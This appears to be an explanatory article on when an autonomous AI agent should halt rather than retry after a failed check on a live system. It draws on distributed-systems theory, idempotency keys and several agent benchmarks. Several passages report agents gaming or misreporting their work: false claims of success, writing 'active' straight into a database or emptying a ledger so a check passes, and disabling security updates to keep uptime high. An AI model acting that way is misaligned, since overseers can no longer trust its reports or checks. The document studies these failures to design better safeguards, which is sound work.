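# When an Autonomous Agent Should Halt Instead of Retrying After a Failed Check

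## Agents that change live systems, and the check after the change

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools are ordinary programs that might, for example, query a database or send an email. When a tool changes something that people depend on, such as a customer's account, the agent can read the system afterwards to check whether the change took effect. If the check fails, the agent may send the same change again, or it may halt and leave the matter to someone else. Network software has had this problem for decades, but an agent can respond in more ways, some of which make things worse.

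### How an agent works

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the tool calls, returns the results, and can block or repeat calls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest is roughly 100 lines, a loop around a single tool that runs shell commands. The big commercial harnesses differ mainly in what they add for safety, recovery and cost control.

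Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one long text, the prompt.
2. From the prompt, the model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
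4. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next step.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

The model has access only to the text that the harness returns, not to the outside system itself. If that text is a one-line timeout error, the model has no other information about the request until it makes another call. The loop Bolin describes has no step that checks the model's final message against what actually happened, and the run ends when the model produces that message, whether or not the work succeeded. Barbaste and colleagues assign stop conditions and recovery from failure to this same loop, so an operator can put a rule about halting in the harness's code as well as in the model's instructions.

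### What changes on a live system

A coding agent mostly edits files in a working copy, where the programmer can discard a bad edit. A live system is one in real use, where a change immediately affects customers, money, data or equipment. Activation is the step that makes a change take effect in the live system, such as switching on an account or deploying a new version of a website. A post-activation check tests whether the system is in the intended state after activation. The agent usually does this with a readback, which reads the system's state without changing it.

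Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents take consequential actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface and used its model Claude to classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering, and one cluster of calls deployed bug fixes and patches to production web applications. About 80% of all calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

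The 0.8% figure is a rate per call, so an agent that makes 300 calls in one task would make two or three that it cannot take back, though such calls surely cluster in certain kinds of work. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These numbers are rough, because the data cover one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. They still suggest that nobody may be watching when a check fails deep into a long task.

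### A customer activation that times out

The running example from here on is a small office task from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026). An agent in a simulated environment must create a customer record, set the customer's status to active, and send exactly one welcome message.

Suppose that the agent creates the record and gets a confirmation. It then sends the activation call. No reply arrives within the time limit, and the harness returns a timeout error. The agent reads the customer's record back, and the record does not show the customer as active. The welcome message has not gone out yet. At this point the agent can do any of the following:

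- **Read again.** Another readback changes nothing on the system. It costs a little time, and it may show something different from the first.
- **Repeat the action.** The agent sends the same activation call again, and the system may carry out the activation a second time.
- **Try another route.** The agent might write "active" straight into the database, or create a second customer record and activate that one. Either adds a new kind of change to the system while the first change may still be under way.
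- **Undo.** The agent deletes the record or sets the status back to inactive. This too is a change, and the agent makes it without knowing what state it is changing.
- **Halt and report.** The agent adds no changes of its own and describes to a person what it sent and what it read. The system stays as it is, apart from anything already on its way.

The agent could also carry on and send the welcome message, perhaps to a customer who cannot log in. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on failures of this kind in a sandbox of simulated services, and "move on" is one of the responses its grading program checks for.

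People describe both a second readback and a second activation call as "trying again", so an instruction such as "retry up to three times" could mean three more reads of the record or three more activations. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a check only observes the system, so the agent can repeat it without adding side effects. Below, "retry" means only sending the same action again.

The harm from a second activation call depends on what the call does. If it only sets a field to "active", repeating it has no further effect, but if it also starts a subscription each time, the customer may end up with two. The agent sees the tool's name and a short description, and may not be able to tell from them whether the call starts a subscription.

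### Why a timeout does not mean failure

The Amazon Web Services essay *Challenges with distributed systems* breaks a call to another machine into eight steps, any of which can fail independently of the rest. The client (here, the agent's harness) puts the request on the network, the network delivers it, the server validates it, and the server updates its own state. Then the server sends a reply, the network delivers it, the client validates it, and the client updates its own state.

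In the example, the customer becomes active at the fourth step. If the network loses the request before that step, the customer stays inactive, but if it loses the reply afterwards, the customer is active and the agent has no confirmation. In both cases, the harness receives no reply before the time limit runs out. A crashed or slow server may look the same to the client, according to *RPCs and Failure*, a Princeton lecture on calls between machines (Freedman, 2024).

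A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. The AWS essay classifies the result as UNKNOWN, separate from success and from every kind of error, and explains, "It may or may not have happened." If the server explicitly refuses the connection, however, the client knows that the request never arrived, so a second attempt cannot duplicate the first. A harness that reports both cases with the same vague error message hides this difference from the model.

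gRPC's *Status Codes*, which documents a widely used system of calls between programs, includes an error for an expired deadline. Under its definition, an operation that changes a system's state may return this error even when it completed successfully, for instance because the reply was late. Cancelling the request may not prevent the change either. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a sender whose request times out should cancel it and stop waiting. But if the cancellation reaches the server after the fourth step, the customer is already active.

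Mansoor and colleagues describe the gap as one between the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, and the effect channel, through which the action changes the server. A timeout is a fault in the response channel. The readback is meant to get round that fault by checking the effects directly. In the example it came back negative, which seems to favour the explanation that the request was lost but does not prove it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) note in *RetryBench* that after a timeout the call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without yet being visible to a later read. As long as the evidence leaves all of these open, the activation has an unknown outcome.

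### Halt, containment and rollback

Halt, containment and rollback are responses to a failed check that are easy to confuse. In a halt, the agent makes no further changes until someone or something with authority lets it continue. Containment prevents further effects but leaves existing ones in place. Rollback returns the system to an earlier state.

A halted agent does not send the welcome message, but the activation call it has already sent may still be in transit or waiting in a queue. Halting does not stop that call. Stopping it would be containment, and setting the customer back to inactive would be rollback. If the call arrived after the rollback, it would make the customer active again.

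### Why software retries, and why an agent makes this riskier

Ordinary software retries because many network failures are brief, such as a lost packet or a server overloaded for a second. Freedman presents resending after a timeout as the simplest scheme for handling failures. The client waits, resends the request a few times, then returns an error to the application. This is fine for requests that only read data, but a request that changes data may be carried out twice. If a server debits $10 from a bank account and the network loses the acknowledgement, the client sends the request again and the server debits another $10. The main remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Engineers have to build support for the key into the service beforehand.

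In one condition of an experiment, Li placed an automatic retry layer between four models and their tools. Following common client software settings, the layer retried up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit, with growing pauses between attempts. The share of faulty episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents still completed nearly all of their tasks, so a test that measured only completion would have missed this drop. The layer retries before the model receives any error, so the model cannot check the record first, even if it otherwise would have.

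The results are similar when the model itself retries. Mansoor and colleagues instructed an agent running on a small Google model to retry failed calls directly, without checking, and allowed one retry per operation. On the customer task, it produced duplicate effects in 20% of runs when faults were rare, 44% at a medium level and 72% when they were frequent. There were only 25 runs at each level, and both experiments injected faults into simulated services, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often duplicates occur in real use. Duplicates should still arise the same way there, since this requires only a lost reply and a service that does not detect repeated requests.

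The two kinds of retry can also multiply. If the harness sends each failing call up to four times and the model, after receiving one error, requests the call again, the service may receive eight activation requests, while the model's record of the conversation would show two.

*ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, found that retries help when a failure is transient and do harm when its cause persists, as with a missing file. When the cause persists, a conventional program soon runs out of attempts and returns an error, and a person looks at it. An agent receives the error as more text in its prompt, and can then take any action its tools allow.

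*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on simulated business systems, describes a run in which Grok 4.6 only had to look up the status of an order. The agent asked the customer for a PIN, which the task did not require, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent tried to authenticate with that PIN 18 times, and the system rejected every attempt with a clear error. During the same run, the agent looked up the order once and got the answer, "Delivered", but it never passed this on, and the run hit its ten-minute limit. The rejected calls did no damage in the simulator, but on a real system 18 failed logins might well have locked the customer's account.

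A programmer who writes a retry loop chooses which request it repeats and can check beforehand whether repeating it is safe, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may chain tools together in unanticipated sequences and turn minor errors into major ones. It also warns that they may take shortcuts that meet only the letter of a goal. For instance, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. In the customer task, an agent could take a similar shortcut by writing "active" directly into the database. Its readback would then pass even if the service never activated the account, removing the failed check that might have alerted someone.

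The agencies advise that, by default, an agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. They put reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. This seems right as a default, but it means the customer waits for the account while a person investigates what may have been a dropped packet. Liu and colleagues make a related point about testing: if a test counts only duplicates, an agent that never finishes a recovery scores well, even when a safe retry was available.

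## What a failed check can mean

In the running example, the activation call timed out and the readback does not show the customer as active. Li lists five outcomes that such a write can have without the agent knowing: the service never executed it, executed it, will execute it later, executed part of it, or executed it more than once. Several of these can produce the same reply and first readback.

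### What may have happened to the customer

- The service never executed the call. The network lost it, or the server crashed first. The customer is inactive and will stay inactive, so the readback is right.
- The service executed the call, but the change is not yet visible. The customer is active and the network lost the reply. The readback went to a copy of the data that had not yet received the change, and returned the old status.
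- The call is still in flight, perhaps in a queue. The customer really is inactive at the moment of the readback, and becomes active a minute later with no further action by anyone. This is a late commit, an action that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it.
- The service executed part of the call. It set the status to active, say, but crashed before it recorded the activation date or opened the subscription. Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may even report success in this case.
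- The service executed the call twice. Some message queues deliver a request again if they are unsure that the first copy arrived. The customer is active and has two subscriptions. There may be no error at all, and a readback of the status passes. Only a check that counts the subscriptions fails.

A check may also fail because another process changed the record. Mansoor and colleagues include the case in which an action fails because something else changed the record after the agent last read it. The change can also come after the action succeeds. For example, a fraud filter might suspend the customer two seconds after a successful activation, in which case the readback would be accurate even though the activation had worked.

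The check itself can also be wrong. It may look up the wrong customer or compare the status with the wrong value. For example, the task in Mansoor and colleagues' paper sets the status to ACTIVE, but the printed condition compares it with "activate". This is presumably an error in the text, since their agents completed the task in the simulator. In running code, such a check would fail for every customer, and an agent told to retry until it passed would keep activating customers who were already active.

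### Writing the check as a condition

Mansoor and colleagues write S for the state of the world before an action and S′ for the state after it. The check is a condition C on S′. With the status value corrected, the condition for the activation step is:

$$C(S') = [\text{status} = \text{ACTIVE}] \wedge [\text{activated\_at} \neq \text{null}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and ∧ means "and". So C is 1 only if the record has the right status and an activation date. The condition does not include the tool's reply.

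For the whole task, the condition also has to require exactly one customer record and exactly one welcome message. If it required "at least one" message, it would pass even when the customer had received three.

A common shortcut is to test only whether the record exists. In the example, this test can't verify the activation, because the agent created the record in the previous step and it exists whether or not the activation ran. The test is also insufficient for Mansoor and colleagues' second task, recording an invoice, because a new row appears both when the write succeeds and when the service fails halfway and leaves the amount blank. Their check therefore also compares the invoice number and the amount.

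Somebody has to write such a condition for each kind of task, because the name of an activation tool doesn't show that the service should also fill in a date. It also helps if the check returns a separate result for each part of the condition, since a single "failed" doesn't show which part failed. A status of ACTIVE with no date suggests a half-finished activation, while an inactive status with no date is consistent with a call that never ran.

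A check on a whole group of records can pass because the group is empty. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a check on a ledger which required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting its contents. In their own published catalogue of agent tasks, they found 47 checks that passed when the thing they were meant to test was missing, all of which had passed review. Similarly, a check that "no customer in today's batch is still inactive" passes if the agent deletes the batch. The remedy is to require first that the expected records exist, and then to test what is in them.

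### Why two answers are too few

C is either 0 or 1, but the agent sees only what a readback returns, which may be an older state than S′. Mansoor and colleagues therefore give their check three possible results: true, false and unknown. A readback of "inactive" five seconds after the timeout should count as unknown. If the check could return only true or false, it would return false, and an agent that retries on false would send a second activation call while the first might still be in the queue.

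Bhardwaj and colleagues also use three results, which they call pass, reject and incapacity, but they allow incapacity only when the check itself cannot run, for instance because someone called it wrongly or its reference file is missing. Empty or malformed output from the agent counts as a rejection. They adopted this rule after finding that 24 of their own checkers had returned "could not tell" for broken output. Those runs stopped even though the agent could have fixed the problem, and 84 of 233 deliberately damaged test cases dropped out of the error statistics.

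This rule suits files that an agent has just written to a local disk, where a file the check can't find doesn't exist. It is too strict for many live systems, where an empty search result may only mean that the search index hasn't caught up. On a live system, a check can return "unknown" because the readback failed or because it succeeded too early to be conclusive. The check should record which of these happened. If the service refused the readback, someone has to fix the agent's permissions, but if the readback was too early, the agent only has to wait and read again.

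### Read delay, second by second

Many services keep several copies of their data. A write reaches one copy first and the others later, and if no new writes arrive, all the copies eventually agree. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Li describes it with a lag λ, where a read at time t shows only the changes the service made before t − λ.

In Li's simulated services, one search index lags by 120 seconds, and one kind of late commit takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends the call. Suppose both apply to the customer activation, the harness waits 30 seconds for a reply, and the agent checks the status through the search index.

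| Time | Event | Actual status | Status in the search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness sends the activation call | inactive | inactive |
| 30 s | The harness stops waiting and returns a timeout error | inactive | inactive |
| 35 s | The agent reads the status | inactive | inactive |
| 90 s | The service executes the call | active | inactive |
| 150 s | The agent reads again, 120 s after the error | active | inactive |
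| 210 s | The index catches up | active | active |

The agent that reads at 150 seconds looked up the lag in the documentation and waited that long, but it counted from the error. It should have counted from the moment the service executed the call, which it had no way of knowing. Agents in Li's experiments made the same mistake, and Li proves that reading alone cannot rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how long a call can stay in flight.

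The lag, at least, is often avoidable. From 90 seconds on, reading the customer's own record in the main database would have shown the right status. Documentation from billing software companies covers this difference. Chargebee's *Read consistency* warns that a list filtered by status may contain an earlier state of a record, and advises developers to retrieve the single record to verify their own writes. Stripe's *Search customers* tells developers not to use search right after a write if they need strictly up-to-date data. New data normally becomes searchable in less than a minute, but during outages it can be up to an hour behind. Calls also tend to time out during outages, so the normal delay is a poor guide to how long an agent should wait after a timeout.

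### What makes a check trustworthy

A check should inspect the system itself and ignore the tool's own report of success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 158 commands that ask a question before they act, such as "Are you sure?". Most harnesses close the program's input when no terminal is attached, so nobody can answer. Some programs then skip the action but still exit with status 0, the usual code for success. This happened for 18 of 156 commands, or 11.5%, including a Docker command for clearing out unused data, which removed nothing. The researchers deliberately chose commands that ask questions, so the rate applies only to those. But if the activation were a script that asked for confirmation, the agent could receive a success code for a customer who was never activated.

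Agents' own reports are also unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent claimed success but the system's state showed failure. These false claims made up 45–48% of all failures in some parts of the τ²-bench benchmark. Using a second language model as a judge did not help much, because the judges seemed to rely on confident closing language. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that checking the resulting state lowered the rate of wrong final claims by about 0.28 over 144 matched pairs of runs. The benefit varied by model, and one GPT model gained nothing because it already avoided such claims.

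The check also has to come after the last change. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had agents design mechanical parts by writing code, and returned measurements of each part to the agent. At first, an agent could revise its code and declare the part done before seeing measurements of the new version. A stricter rule accepted "done" only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. The feedback was otherwise identical. Under the stricter rule, the number of wrong parts that agents declared done fell from 14 of 156 to 5 of 156. In the customer task, a readback from before the agent's latest write should therefore not count as evidence. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that similarly ties each piece of evidence to a version of the code. It reports one case in which the workflow stopped rather than reuse an outdated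 approval and outdated test results.

Even a fresh readback can refer to the wrong change. A customer who was active last year, lapsed and then signed up again may still have last year's activation date, which would pass the condition above because it only checks that the date is not empty. A better condition requires a date later than when the agent sent the call, allowing for small differences between the two machines' clocks. The check should also look up the customer by the ID that the service returned when the agent created the record, since two customers can share a name.

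The agent should not grade its own work. When an agent in *StateAct* (2026) tries to finish a task, the harness starts a separate checker that receives the original instruction and access to the machine, with editing blocked. The checker never sees the agent's plan or its reasons for thinking the task is done, so a persuasive account cannot sway it. It also rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. This separation would also guard against errors in the agent's reading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes accept faulty data without noticing.

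A separate checker is not enough if the agent controls the value the checker reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check self-attested. An agent that writes "active" straight into the database could also fill in the date, which would make C true. The check needs evidence that the agent cannot write, such as the service's own activation log or a test login.

Checkers also tend to look better than they are. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened theirs, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their faulty checks and then found no wrong acceptances in 209 damaged test cases. When they ran the same checks, unchanged, on a new family of defects, the rate of wrong acceptances was 23.3%. A check that has been tested only against failures someone had already thought of is likely to miss others.

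### Proof-or-Stop

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these requirements into a rule for coding agents. Software passes through stages such as "reviewed", "tested" and "done", and an agent's statement that it has reached a stage counts only as a claim. The system lets the work advance only with evidence that is fresh, belongs to the current state of the source code, and can be verified mechanically. "Proof" here means evidence that meets the conditions for moving from one stage to the next, not a proof that the program is correct.

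Their main experiment compared ways of controlling the agent's loop. It counted the runs in which work passed the tests the agent could see but failed hidden ones, and the loop made the problem worse. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with an injected fault under a simple loop, and in 2 of 1,800 under the gated loop. A third version, with nearly the same computing budget as the gated loop, had a reviewer whose verdict did not block progress, and it produced 14 such cases. This comparison is the most useful for an operator because it suggests that adding a reviewer removes some of the errors, and that letting a failed review stop the work removes most of the rest.

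In separate tests, the system ran 10 scenarios without human supervision and never wrongly declared work done, and it rejected 18 kinds of tampering with its evidence. The absolute gain in the main experiment was small, about 1.6 percentage points, because the simple loop also rarely made things worse. Huang and colleagues used a single family of models and 24 tasks, and their evidence from real use came from their own project.

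In the customer task, the rule would let the agent send the welcome message only if a readback of that customer's ID, made after the agent's last write, satisfied C. Otherwise the agent would stop. The rule does not transfer perfectly from source code to customer records. Version control gives every state of the source code its own identifier, so a program can tell exactly which version a test result belongs to. A customer record may have a version number or a "last modified" time, or neither.

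### Checking before the action

All of these checks come after the change. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues that this is too late for silent failures, in which an action has the wrong effect but raises no error. A test passes if it does not cover the damaged part, and a person cannot inspect everything a fast agent does. Suppose the agent mixes up two digits and activates customer 4127 instead of 4172. The readback of 4172 correctly fails, but it does not show that 4127 was activated. If the agent then activates 4172, the readback passes and 4127 remains active by mistake.

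Althoubi proposes a lightweight automatic check before each action, which refuses invalid or ambiguous actions and returns an error that the agent can act on. Althoubi tested this on 9,930 shell command examples for 482 tools. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10% of the valid ones. All of the false alarms came from the part that compares a command's options with those listed in the tool's help text. Checking only whether the tool exists and whether the syntax is correct caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

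Whether a code edit fails silently depends on how it identifies its target. An edit that uses line numbers lands in the wrong place if the file has shifted by one line since the agent read it. Such edits silently corrupted 99.1% of files. If the edit instead quotes the text to be replaced and the harness requires an exact match, it either finds that text or fails with an error. These edits produced no silent failures. Althoubi's most cautious method made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits on shifted or reformatted files, while a looser method applied 98%.

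A wrong customer ID, like a wrong line number, may still point to something. If the activation call also had to include the customer's email address, the harness could check both against the record and refuse the call if they didn't match. Althoubi did not test calls to business systems and created the errors artificially, so the percentages may not apply to agents' real mistakes.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) used real agent errors in *StateMirror*. Their detector looks for calls by coding agents that refer to things that do not exist, such as a missing file. It takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score of 0.817, which combines precision and coverage, implies that it found about 72% of the invalid calls. It missed the rest partly because it lets a call through whenever it cannot tell whether the call is valid.

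Both methods test whether an action can run as written, not whether it is a good idea, so a valid call to activate a customer who asked to be deleted would pass. A check before the call also cannot prevent a timeout, because the network loses the message later. Such a check does make a failed readback easier to interpret, since the agent can rule out a misspelt status or a nonexistent customer. The table shows the results of the different checks for the activation. The complete check is the two-part condition C, and the check before the call includes the comparison of email addresses.

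| What happened | Tool's reply | Does the record exist? | Complete check | Check before the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | timeout | passes | fails | passes |
| Executed, not yet visible | timeout | passes | fails, passes once the change is visible | passes |
| Still in flight | timeout | passes | fails, passes once the call has taken effect and is visible | passes |
| Partly executed | timeout or success | passes | fails | passes |
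| Executed twice | often success | passes | passes, unless it also counts subscriptions | passes |
| Wrong customer activated | success | passes | fails, but does not reveal the other customer | refuses the call |

Soon after the timeout, every check in the table gives the same result whether the service never received the call or still has it in its queue. Waiting can distinguish the two cases only if the operator knows the longest time a call can stay in the queue, and Li notes that few services publish that limit.

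## When repeating the action is safe

In the running example, the activation call timed out and a readback returned "inactive", but the activation could still commit late. Suppose also that each activation opens a subscription, so a second one costs the customer money. Whether the agent may repeat the call depends on what the evidence rules out and how the service handles repeated calls.

### The RetryBench rule

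Liu and colleagues state a condition for a justified retry:

$$\text{AdmitRetry}(a; o, c) = \text{ProtectedReplay}(a, c) \lor \forall w \in W(o, c)\,[\text{Terminal}(w) \land \text{EffectFree}(w)]$$

Here a is the proposed retry, including its idempotency key if it has one, and o is what the agent has observed, in this case the timeout and the negative readback. The contract c is what the service guarantees about its reads and about repeated calls. W(o, c) is the set of all situations, or "worlds", that fit both the observations and the contract. ∨ means "or", and ∀ means "for every".

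A retry is justified if an idempotency key protects it, or if the agent can be certain that the first call has ended without any effect. A negative readback alone does not justify a retry, because the first call may still be waiting in a queue, or the service may have executed it but the search index may not show the result yet.

Repeating an action is safe if the agent can confirm that the original request will never take effect. RetryBench's simulated service has a lookup for the request itself, rather than the customer's record, that returns "not executed" only when the request has failed and can no longer run. An operator could ask the provider of a real service for the same kind of lookup.

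Liu and colleagues require W to contain at least one world. If the observations contradict the contract, W is empty, and a statement about every world in an empty set is automatically true. The formula would then permit the retry just when the agent's information is least reliable. An agent that finds such a contradiction should not retry.

RetryBench has a model make one decision after a timeout, then computes the outcome of that decision in each of three worlds. The table applies this scoring to the customer's case and gives the final number of subscriptions.

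| Agent's choice | Justified retry? | Never executed | Still in flight | Executed, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key or none | no | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | not a retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report the task as complete | not a retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that sends the call again without protection gets the right result if the first call never ran. RetryBench still counts this as an unsupported retry, because the agent had the same evidence as in the two worlds where retrying creates a duplicate. Reporting the outcome as unresolved never creates a duplicate, but in one world it leaves the customer without a subscription until someone follows up. The scoring weights the three worlds equally, though they may not be equally common in practice.

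### How an idempotency key works

It is easy to make a change happen at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by sending requests until one is confirmed. As AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains, exactly once is harder, and services use keys to achieve it. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft web standard, describe the procedure:

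1. The client creates a unique value, preferably a random one, and sends it with the request.
2. If the service has not seen the key before, it processes the request normally.
3. If the key arrives again after the first request has finished, the service replies as though the request had just been completed, without repeating the work.
4. If the key arrives again while the first request is still running, the service returns a conflict error. The client can send the same request again later.
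5. If the key arrives with different content, the service refuses the request.

With a key, the order in which the two activation calls arrive no longer matters. If the second call overtakes the first, the service executes the second and does nothing when the first arrives with the same key.

Services differ in how they handle retries after a failed first attempt. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the company's payment API stores its reply to the first request and returns it to every retry with the same key, even if that reply was a server error. Retrying is then safe, but it returns the same error each time. The second version tries to finish work that failed or stopped halfway. An operator should know which behaviour applies, because an agent told to "retry with the same key until it succeeds" may never succeed under the first version.

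### An extra key in the prompt

Even when a valid key is available, a model may not choose it. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a prompt with a timeout, a negative readback, the original key and a full explanation of what keys do. In some versions they added one line containing a second key, which was useless because the original request had not included it. A tool log, for instance, could similarly introduce a leftover key from another operation into an agent's prompt.

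GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the original key in all 40 decisions under every version. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on how the extra line described the second key:

| Description of the extra key | Used the original key | Used the extra key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
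| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The word "recovery" seems to have suggested to Luna that the extra key was meant for this situation. Luna did no better when Liu and colleagues tried three similar phrases, such as "Possible recovery key". It used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions with those phrases, compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral ones. The line marked "not a recommendation" had an odder effect, in that it caused no wrong retries, but Luna often gave up on a recovery that was available and safe.

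In a separate study, the prompt offered no key and either called the evidence "weak" or did not describe it. Terra and GPT-5.4 still mostly chose to retry, though less often when "retry" was the first option. With the "weak" label, GPT-5.4 retried 27 of 48 times when "retry" came first and 112 of 144 times when it came later. Liu and colleagues do not count these retries as errors because the prompt never explained that reads could be out of date.

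These results come from four invented software tasks, run with the models' reasoning switched off, so they don't measure how often agents pick the wrong key. They do give a reason to have the harness store the key and attach it to the retry, so that the model doesn't choose it.

### Why reading is not enough

Li proves two results about an agent in this position. The first concerns a write that accepts no key and adds a new effect each time it executes. The call times out at t₀, and the service either never executes it or executes it at t₀ + δ. Reads lag by λ, as before.

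Take any policy that bases its decisions only on what the agent can observe, and suppose that in the first world it always completes the task within some time T. Then if δ is greater than T + λ, the policy always creates a duplicate in the second world. The proof has four steps:

1. In the first world, the customer becomes active only if the agent sends the call again. The policy always completes the task within T, so it sends the second call by t₀ + T at the latest.
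2. In the second world, the first call takes effect at t₀ + δ, and no read shows this before t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every read returns the same result in both worlds.
3. Since δ is greater than T + λ, the agent reaches its decision before the worlds start to look different. It therefore sends the second call in the second world too.
4. The first call then takes effect as well, and the customer has two subscriptions.

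Suppose the agent always decides within ten minutes whether to repeat the call, and the index lags by two minutes. If the original call lands more than twelve minutes after the timeout, the result is a duplicate. A better model would not help, because there is nothing to find during those minutes. A policy can avoid the duplicate by sometimes halting with the task unfinished, or by getting information from outside the readbacks, such as from a person who can inspect the service.

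If the agent knows that a call can stay in flight for at most Δ, it can also wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and read the record once more. If the record still shows no activation, the first call never executed, which satisfies the second condition in the RetryBench rule.

Li's second result is that keys remove the problem. Suppose the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeated calls, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent then sends the same call with the same key until it gets a confirmation, the call takes effect exactly once. At most one copy takes effect because all copies, including any still in a queue, carry the same key. At least one does because the agent continues until the service confirms.

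This proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. Stripe's first version, for instance, does not resume a half-finished request, and the proof does not include a time limit after which the service deletes a key.

### Li's experiment

Li then measured how often agents created duplicates in LIMBO, a sandbox that simulates social media, billing, ticketing, email, database and software deployment services. The agents had office tasks, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance department, and each instruction ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. A program counted the effects in the sandbox's ledger, and a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

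The study covers 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at one task. The main comparison, with 7,484 episodes, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft in a minimal harness. LIMBO injects twelve kinds of fault. Some calls time out or return a general server error (HTTP 500), either before or after the service has executed them. Others time out and execute later, after a fixed or random delay. A batch can stop halfway, and a call can arrive twice. The other four faults return clear errors: a temporary outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed field.

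The table shows how often agents created duplicates under four of these faults. Li classes six models as frontier, meaning the most capable, and two as weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only part of its runs, and Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

| Fault | What the agent received | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, reply lost | timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
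| Executed, misleading error | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 s after sending | timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always read the record before repeating a call that had timed out. This works if the service has already executed the call, but when the service commits late, the read finds nothing. In 297 late-commit episodes, the agent repeated the call within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these episodes ended with a duplicate. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating the call, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all of the 123 were using a lagging read path and had measured their wait from the error. Of the 84 agents that never repeated the call, about 1% failed to get exactly one effect.

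Results on late commits ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. The models were almost identical on double delivery, because the agent received a success message and had no reason to check anything. Only a key sent with the first attempt could have prevented those duplicates.

When the service had never executed the call, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and created duplicates in 0.6%, so the careful models were still willing to retry. Li also compared pairs of episodes that were identical except for whether the timed-out call had been executed. The agents' first actions matched in 87% of pairs, at least as often as in two runs of the same episode (82%), so the agents had no hidden clue about whether the call had been executed.

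Li estimated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. For faults that an immediate readback can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the service's contract for 30%. For late commits and double delivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. This split is exploratory because Li had planned a single analysis of all the faults and added it later, but the results agree with the proof.

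Li also found that removing the request to do everything exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a readback can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Operators who leave out this request should probably expect the higher rates. Agents showed no sign of being more careful with irreversible actions. They repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases, and reversible actions in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

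A model's results can depend heavily on the form of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in the RetryBench key test, and in a related single-decision test it chose "unresolved" all 128 times. In Li's sandbox, where it could make up to 40 tool calls per episode, it created duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differed, so these results are compatible. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may leave one decision open and still write again a few steps later.

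### When a readback does worse than none

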